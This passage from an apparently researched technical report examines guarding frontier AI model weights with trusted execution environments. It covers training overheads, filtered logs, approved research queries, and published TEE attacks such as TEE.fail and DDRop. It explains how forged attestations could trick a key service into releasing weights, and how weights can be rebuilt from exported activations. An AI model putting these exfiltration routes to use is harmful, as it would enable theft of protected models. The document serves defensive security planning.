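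Verma and Drean's tests were small. They ran each configuration once with protection and once without, typically for 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from finished examples. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, so the slowdown from protected inference matters too. Using inference software not adapted to protected mode, they found that each token from Kimi K2.6, a large model, took 49% to 118% longer on eight B300s. The slowdown was much smaller with adapted software on a smaller model, so an owner should choose and tune the inference software before budgeting for a run.

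#### How much of the slowdown is encryption

In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) attributed nearly all the slowdown to encryption between GPUs. They examined training in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs have to add up their gradients. By default, they pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, and each GPU decrypts what it receives and encrypts what it sends on. With *n* GPUs, one such exchange requires 4 × (*n* − 1) encryption and decryption operations, counting both ends of each transfer.

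Training a large model requires many exchanges per step. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, required 142, which comes to 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Training took 41.6 times as long as without protection on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight, where the protection accounted for 98.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues then grouped the gradients into bigger packets, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Training on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as without protection. With larger models, developers divide the weights between GPUs instead of giving each a full copy. When Lee and colleagues did this with two GPUs, training took 21% longer than without protection.

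The two sets of results differ so much mainly because Lee and colleagues had to imitate the protection. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the team wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. For language models, it closely matched a real protected H100. But a single GPU exchanges no gradients, so that check did not cover gradient exchange, which dominated their results. They also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, so the overhead was large relative to the small amount of computation.

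Verma and Drean measured the real links between GPUs. For large transfers, the B300s kept 89% of their normal bandwidth with encryption. The H200s kept 94%, although they do not encrypt these links. Each exchange also took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer on the B300s and 9 to 13 on the H200s. Since the delay is almost the same with and without encryption, most of it must have another cause, which Verma and Drean think is NVIDIA's firmware. They do not divide the 18% to 32% losses by cause, so the exact share due to encryption is unknown. Their measurements are still the better guide to current hardware, and they suggest that encrypting the links between GPUs causes only a small part of the total loss.

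The H200 setup is also less protected, because an attacker who can tap the links between the GPUs would see unencrypted data. The B300 figures are therefore more relevant for valuable weights.

### The distance to a frontier training run

A full post-training run on the example model would need at least 13 machines with eight H200s each, because the weights and optimiser state take up 14 TB and each machine has about 1.1 TB of GPU memory. The owner could keep the optimiser state in ordinary memory, as Yao and He did, but it would then have to cross the link between CPU and GPU, where protected mode adds the most overhead. Pinned memory sped up Yao and He's training, but it would not help with these transfers, because Verma and Drean found that it kept only about a fifth of its normal transfer speed in protected mode.

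Pre-training inside a TEE is much further off. The published measurements cover at most eight GPUs, while even Solar Open took 480 and leading developers use many thousands. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on cryptography and AI, says that with current tools and hardware, confidential computing can add substantial overhead to training that moves a lot of data.

Lee and colleagues expect a new bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, because data going to another machine has to pass through the CPU's TEE. They cite an NVIDIA figure of 4 GB per second for encryption on the CPU. If two machines each trained a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, each would have to send 140 GB of 16-bit gradients per step, which would take 35 seconds at that speed. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters would need about 0.14 seconds. Across machines, adapters could therefore lose less throughput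 than full training, even though they lose more within one machine. Faster CPU encryption or less frequent exchanges would reduce both times.

Newer hardware should help. Tinfoil expects NVIDIA's Vera Rubin to allow TEEs that span several machines, which would be useful for large-scale private training. Verma and Drean expect hardware encryption at the edge of the GPU to remove the staging area. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter post, elsiejang1 writes that deployed weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and datacentre in use. The same would apply to training, so a developer that trains on several kinds of chip would need TEEs on all of them.

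Training an adapter on one machine is the most an owner could do today with much confidence. It could suit a small, late stage of post-training, such as adding a sensitive skill. No one has demonstrated training a frontier model in TEEs from the first step.

### Debugging and studying a model nobody can read

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that TEEs could in principle cover a model's whole life, from pre-training to inference, but that training in them requires bigger changes to a developer's infrastructure and makes models harder to debug and train.

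The warning is plausible, because when training goes wrong, an engineer may want to log in to the machine, pause the program, look at individual weights or load a crash dump. A TEE is designed to prevent this kind of access. Researchers who study a model's internals have the same problem for longer, because they need access for as long as they are studying the model.

#### Rehearsals and filtered logs

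Engineers can find many bugs before the real run by training a small model with the same code on ordinary machines. They can also run the TEE in debug mode with random weights, which tests the attestation and key exchange without exposing anything secret. Tinfoil offers a debug mode for this. These tests won't catch faults that appear only in large models or after weeks of training.

For those, engineers need information from the run itself. The TEE could release a fixed set of numbers at each step, such as the model's error and the size of the gradients, and block free text and memory dumps. If it released 100 numbers of 4 bytes each every 10 seconds, the output would be about 3.5 MB a day, or 311 MB over 90 days. That is 0.06% of the example model, which takes up 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Malicious training code could hide weights in the last digits of those numbers, but sending out the whole model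 at this rate would take about 400 years. An error message that can contain any text, or a log without a size limit, would be much more dangerous.

#### Approved queries

Researchers can also send their code to the model. Somebody reviews the code, the TEE runs it, and only the approved result comes out. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how each side could approve or deny every computation, and reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the TEE. The model, GPT-2, and the test questions were both public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial therefore did not show two organisations protecting real secrets.

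Google did that in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in a GPU TEE. The outside evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report, says that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing overhead as the main bottleneck. A company studying its own model would avoid most of the legal work but would still need someone to review the code. That is manageable for a fixed test but would be a heavy burden for a researcher who changes an experiment twenty times a day.

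The report also mentions a gap in the audit. Google publishes the source code of the operating system used in the TEE, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the build needs private signing keys, so they have to rely on an external check of the build process.

#### Looking inside the model

Some research requires the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s in a TEE and recorded its activations with an open-source tool. The system Pour Demain proposes would also let researchers alter activations and see the effect on the model.

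Protection made this kind of research 33% to 38% slower. Most of the slowdown occurs because the tool turns off a feature that lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of commands, so the CPU has to send each command separately. On one model, a test took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool outside a TEE and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside one. Researchers who already accept the slowdown from the tool would probably accept the additional slowdown from the TEE.

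#### How permitted outputs can reveal weights

Activations can give the weights away. In a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*, suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and columns. A researcher who records 8,192 sufficiently different inputs *x* and the matching outputs *y* can put them side by side in two tables, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

*W* = *Y* *X*⁻¹

The two tables together contain only twice as many numbers as *W*. Because of rounding errors, the researcher would need somewhat more data in practice, but would still not have to break into the TEE. Letting researchers export raw activations therefore gradually leaks the model. It is much safer to analyse the activations inside the TEE and release only a short result, such as how often a feature was active across 10,000 prompts.

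The limit also has to apply to all of a researcher's queries together, because a reviewer might approve a hundred harmless-looking requests that together reveal a layer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for studying a model's internals, with controls on what leaves the TEE to limit how much anyone could extract. It describes the underlying TEE technology as ready for production but says the interface still has to be built and tested. Until then, a developer that finishes its models in TEEs has to choose between slower research and a larger risk of leaks.

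### What frontier developers say they do

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it finishes its models inside TEEs. Google's pilot comes closest, but it evaluated an existing model, and Isaac and colleagues do not say that Google trained or quantised that model in a TEE. Anthropic helped write the recommendation without saying that it follows it. A developer that did finish its models in a TEE could publish attestations linking the hash of its base model to that of its deployed file, much as PREPARE does, and outsiders could check the claim without seeing any weights.

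## When the TEE itself is broken

Whether an owner destroys its plaintext copies or finishes the model inside a TEE, the weights are only as secure as the TEE. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight attacks on the Intel and AMD processors that provide TEEs, and at least three of the attacks need less than $1,000 of equipment. Some let an attacker read memory inside a genuine TEE. Others let an attacker forge an attestation, so that the KMS sends the data key to a machine that doesn't protect it.

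### Why a forged attestation passes every check

An attacker who reads a TEE's memory gets whatever the program has decrypted, including the weights. To get the weights this way, they have to attack a machine that is running the model.

An attacker who has stolen a processor's signing key can forge attestations from anywhere. If they request the example model's data key from an ordinary server, the usual checks all pass:

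- The signature is valid because the manufacturer certified the stolen key.
- The measurement is on the approved list because the attacker copied it from the real program, which isn't secret.
- The challenge is fresh because the KMS has just issued it.
- The certificate is not on a revocation list because nobody knows about the theft.

The KMS encrypts the data key with the attestation's public key, which belongs to the attacker's server. That server recovers the data key, decrypts the model and saves a 2 TB plaintext file, while the KMS logs an ordinary release. Help Net Security points out the same limit in OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, where a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or extracted.

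Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the service provider must guarantee that the private key behind its attestations has not leaked. But a provider can guarantee this only for its own machines. If the key-release policy accepts every up-to-date processor of a certain type, an attacker can buy one and extract its attestation key at home.

The attacker also needs the ciphertext, because the 32-byte data key contains none of the model. That is a weak barrier if the ciphertext is in ordinary storage, as it usually is in designs for encrypted delivery. An owner who wants to protect against a broken TEE should restrict access to the ciphertext too, even though encryption was supposed to make that unnecessary.

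If the key exists only inside the TEE that runs the model, the attacker has no external KMS to deceive. They could still pose as a replacement TEE that needs a copy of the key, or as the TEE to which the owner first sends the weights. In the second case, they would receive the model itself and wouldn't need any ciphertext.

### Physical attacks on memory

A processor exchanges data with its memory modules over the memory bus. TEEs encrypt this data, but an attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory to monitor or disturb the traffic.

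Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext change and then change back knows that the data did the same, and can gradually match ciphertexts to known values. The encryption also lacks a freshness check, so the processor accepts an old version of the data as if it were current. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large models need that much memory, so returning to the older design would not suit them.

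Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*), then extended it to newer memory as TEE.fail. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes the fourth attack in the table.

| Attack | Hardware | Equipment | Result |
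|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | Extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and a signing key from a program in an AMD TEE |
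| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Read another TEE's memory and forged attestations on TDX |

All four attacks require physical access to the server. Before TEE.fail, the published estimate for equipment to watch a memory bus was about $170,000, and some companies argued that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues took their key from an up-to-date machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully trusted.

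These devices have also become harder to detect. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. After that one visit, they can carry out the attack entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's TEE into debug mode and read its memory without changing its attestation status.

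Vendors do not plan to fix these flaws in existing processors. Intel said that Battering RAM and WireTap were outside the protection it had promised in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack of that name. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, and that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD.

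Intel suggested a stronger integrity mode on its newer processors as a partial defence against Battering RAM. DDRop shows that this mode would stop an attacker from switching a victim's TEE into debug mode, but not from forging the measurement of a TEE that the attacker started.

### Attacks that need only software

An intruder who takes over a server remotely can't install an interposer, but four attacks published in 2026 need only software. All four break AMD's SEV-SNP and require control of the host. TEEs are supposed to withstand an attacker with that control, so these flaws are harder to dismiss as out of scope.

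- StackWarp lets the host run its own code inside a TEE. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), AMD rated it medium severity and had released most of the updates before the researchers went public in January.
- Fabricked gives the host full access to a TEE's memory and lets it forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time, and that AMD released firmware updates.
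- *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on the Infinity Fabric, the part of the processor that routes data between its components, with the same two results. It requires control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, as Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, explains.
- *SKYFALL* lets the host read data that a TEE has left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned it a CVE.

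Fabricked and Mior let an attacker make a genuine AMD processor sign a false measurement without stealing a signing key, so that the attacker's own program appears to be the approved one. The KMS then releases the data key to that program, which is written to leak the weights.

These results don't show that AMD's TEEs are less secure than Intel's overall, since DDRop got further on Intel. No published report appears to describe the theft of a frontier model this way. The personal blog Unmitigated Risk lists the nearest example, HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

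### Do these attacks reach the GPU?

An attacker may be able to get the weights without breaking the GPU's own protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, the model owner checks attestations from both an Intel TEE and the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's attestation, and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's check while running the workload without any TEE.

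Tying the CPU and GPU attestation reports to the same challenge may not stop an attacker who forwards the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and then forges a matching CPU report. To prevent this, the GPU's attestation would have to reliably identify the machine the GPU is attached to, even if the CPU is compromised.

Attestation has another gap on servers with several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tests NVIDIA's B300, reports that a customer could verify the CPU, each GPU's protected mode and the general health of the links between GPUs, but not the software that manages those links or the routing tables in the switches. The host controls both. The links are encrypted, and no one has shown that an attacker can use this gap to get weights.

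Two other attacks concern unprotected GPUs. GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto, corrupts GPU memory by accessing it in patterns that flip nearby bits. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that the researchers read a language model's weights and could go on to take over the host. Error correction blocked that attack, but in August 2026 the same group published GPUThor, which works despite error correction. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists four NVIDIA workstation cards as affected and says there was no patch.

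Neither attack breaks a GPU's TEE. The workstation cards don't have one, and datacentre GPUs use a different kind of memory. The attacks matter more for the owner's training or conversion machines, if those have affected cards that are shared with other users.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design their TEEs for servers whose operators provide the physical security. Intel says that anyone relying on a TEE should understand how well the machine is guarded. For SL4 and SL5, however, RAND requires the TEE itself to include protection against physical attacks.

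The vendors warned customers about this limit, but people often use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator, and the operator guards the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several parties who could get the brief access their attack needs, including datacentre staff, contractors, anyone who handles the server in transit, and authorities that can compel the operator to cooperate.

Which position makes sense depends on where the server is:

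| Location | Who can reach the hardware | Is a TEE without physical protection enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's guarded site | The owner's technicians and suppliers | Often, if at least two people attend all hardware work |
| A large cloud | The provider's technicians, and authorities that can compel the provider | Only if the owner trusts the provider's physical security |
| A customer's building | The customer | Not against a determined customer |

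At its own site, an owner can use the TEE to protect against remote intruders and administrators, and guards to protect against everyone else. This doesn't literally meet RAND's condition, but it addresses the same threat. Its main weakness is that two technicians could collude.

In a large cloud, a TEE limits what thousands of the provider's administrators can do remotely, which is worth having even if a few technicians could still attack the hardware. An owner worried about state-backed theft has to consider which government could order the provider to open a server, because no TEE on the market is designed to withstand that.

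NVIDIA's architecture for on-premises deployment doesn't cover physical attacks, so a developer that sells a frontier model this way is relying partly on the contract and on the customer having more to lose than to gain from stealing the weights. That may be reasonable when the customer is a bank, but not when the weights need SL4.

### What the SL5 Standard says accelerators lack

Hardware that would settle this dispute doesn't exist yet. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires an accelerator, such as a GPU, to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, intercepts the connections between chips or physically attacks the device. They identify three gaps in current products:

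- NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE in the CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code. The standard wants the accelerator to control both itself.
- Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The standard asks for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory.
- Current products can't prevent "composition attacks", in which a compromised host combines individually permitted operations to leak data. For instance, one operation might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send out whatever the buffer contains.

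TEE.fail gives a practical reason to worry about the dependence on the CPU, since forging the CPU's attestation was enough to pass NVIDIA's check. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the CPU and verifies the order in which the accelerator runs its tasks. Another option is to group operations into larger units, then check that no unit or combination of units can leak data. Developers could do that without the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

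The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but new security hardware takes years to develop. The draft therefore urges developers to get involved while vendors are still designing a chip's architecture. Few companies besides the largest customers are likely to have much influence at that stage.

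### Releasing keys only to listed machines

Until then, the most useful defence is to limit which machines can get the key. Each processor has its own certificate, so the owner can give the KMS a list of certificates for specific servers at a guarded site. Intel suggests that platform owners identify their certificates for this purpose. According to Chuang and colleagues, some cryptocurrency projects began to adopt such lists, or checks on the server's location, after the TEE.fail disclosure.

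If the owner runs the model on 50 servers and releases the weights only to a list of those servers' processors, an attacker needs a signing key from one of them, and a key from a processor bought second-hand won't work. Without the list, a signing key from any processor of the accepted type could unlock the weights.

The list doesn't help if an attacker gets physical access to one of the 50 servers on it, because they can extract its key and then forge its attestations from anywhere. The owner could also unknowingly list a server that arrived with an interposer already inside. Thiergart and colleagues call for critical hardware to be physically inspected before use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

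Each time a failed server is replaced, the list needs a new entry, which should require the same two-person approval as any other change to the key-release policy. In a large cloud, the owner may not know which physical server it will get, so it has to rely on the provider to supply and vouch for the list.

Location checks are less precise because an ordinary attestation describes the software, not where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverted a connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine. His team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A KMS that encrypts its reply with a public key from inside the TEE is better protected than one that relies on the connection alone,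 but only while that TEE is intact.

The owner can add network restrictions so that the KMS answers only requests from the guarded site and the ciphertext never leaves that site. Someone with a stolen signing key would then also have to break into the site's network.

### Tamper detection, updates and revocation

A server can be designed to react when someone opens it, for example by erasing sensitive data, as Thiergart and colleagues mention. This protects the weights, but a false alarm could erase the only copy of the key, so the owner needs other TEEs that hold the key before turning this feature on.

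Operators can detect possible tampering without special hardware, because a technician normally has to switch a server off to fit an interposer between the processor and a memory module. An unexplained shutdown is therefore a reason to take a server off the approved list until somebody has inspected it. This doesn't help if the tampering happens during planned maintenance, so two people should attend that too.

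Firmware updates work well against software attacks if the owner installs the update on every server, then raises the minimum firmware version in the key-release policy and makes each server attest again before it gets the key. *SGX.fail* describes Intel's version of this process for SGX, in which updates and new attestations let users regain trust in a processor after a compromise.

One update may not remove the underlying weakness. Mior exploited the same component as Fabricked, and SKYFALL used gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks. AMD was told about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before publication, and anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it during that time. Updates also can't repair the memory encryption, which is built into the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption with microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer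 can update.

Revocation means the KMS or the manufacturer stops accepting a processor's certificate. It works only once someone knows the processor's key has been stolen, and a device that only reads traffic on the memory bus may leave no trace in the server's logs. The only sign may be a key release that doesn't match a planned server start.

By that point, revocation can only prevent further releases. It can't recall weights that the attacker has already decrypted.

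### Moving a model off broken hardware

The hardest case is when a generation of processors turns out to be broken and the owner has no plaintext original. The owner then has to move the weights to another TEE from the one that is in doubt.

An external KMS makes this much easier. The owner replaces the broken TEE generation with a new one in the key-release policy. A new TEE then obtains the data key, decrypts the stored ciphertext and re-encrypts the model with a new key. The old TEEs don't have to take part. People who hold shares of a recovery key can do the same by combining their shares inside a new TEE.

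At SL5, RAND forbids recovery keys, so the key may exist only inside the old TEEs. Suppose three of them hold it when researchers publish an attack that nobody can patch. The owner could proceed as follows:

1. Cut the three servers off from the network, except for a link to the new hardware. This stops anyone with a forged attestation from asking them for the key. They have to stay on, because a restart would erase it, which also rules out any firmware update that needs a restart.
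2. Guard the servers and inspect them for added devices, with at least two people present until the move is over.
3. Approve the new TEE. Several named people check its hardware in person and sign its public key. The old program should require those signatures as well as a valid attestation.
4. Transfer the model over an encrypted connection. The new TEE computes the model's hash and compares it with the one that the owner recorded when it finished the weights.
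5. Encrypt the model with a new data key, test it, and set up further new TEEs. Only then switch off the old servers and delete the old ciphertext.

The hash in step 4 would show whether the weights were altered, but not whether anyone copied them before the move. The owner has to judge that from how well the servers were guarded and how long the flaw existed. If the servers were in a customer's building, the owner would be wise to treat the model as possibly stolen.

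Step 3 works only if the old program already had a rule for sending the model to a different type of hardware. The owner can't add one later, because the changed program couldn't obtain the key. Without the rule, the owner would have to keep running the model on suspect hardware or train it again. In principle, the owner could also extract the weights by using the published attack on its own servers, but that would create the plaintext copy it had tried to avoid.

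TEE.fail and DDRop affect both Intel and AMD processors, so switching from one to the other would do little against an attacker with physical access. Moving the model to a better-guarded building would help more.

Keeping the model in two makers' TEEs from the start makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose each maker's hardware has a 10% chance of a serious break in a given year, independently of the other's. With both, the chance of having no sound copy to migrate from falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance that at least one breaks and exposes the weights rises from 10% to 19%. Flaws common to both makers' hardware reduce the benefit further. For most owners of dangerous models, theft is worse than loss, so a single well-guarded type of TEE with a tested migration rule is probably the better choice.

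Owners can rehearse the move when a manufacturer retires a TEE on schedule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will stop including SGX in new server processors after its upcoming Diamond Rapids generation but will support existing systems into the early 2030s. Owners whose keys depend on SGX therefore have several years to move them to TDX or another TEE while the old hardware still receives security updates.
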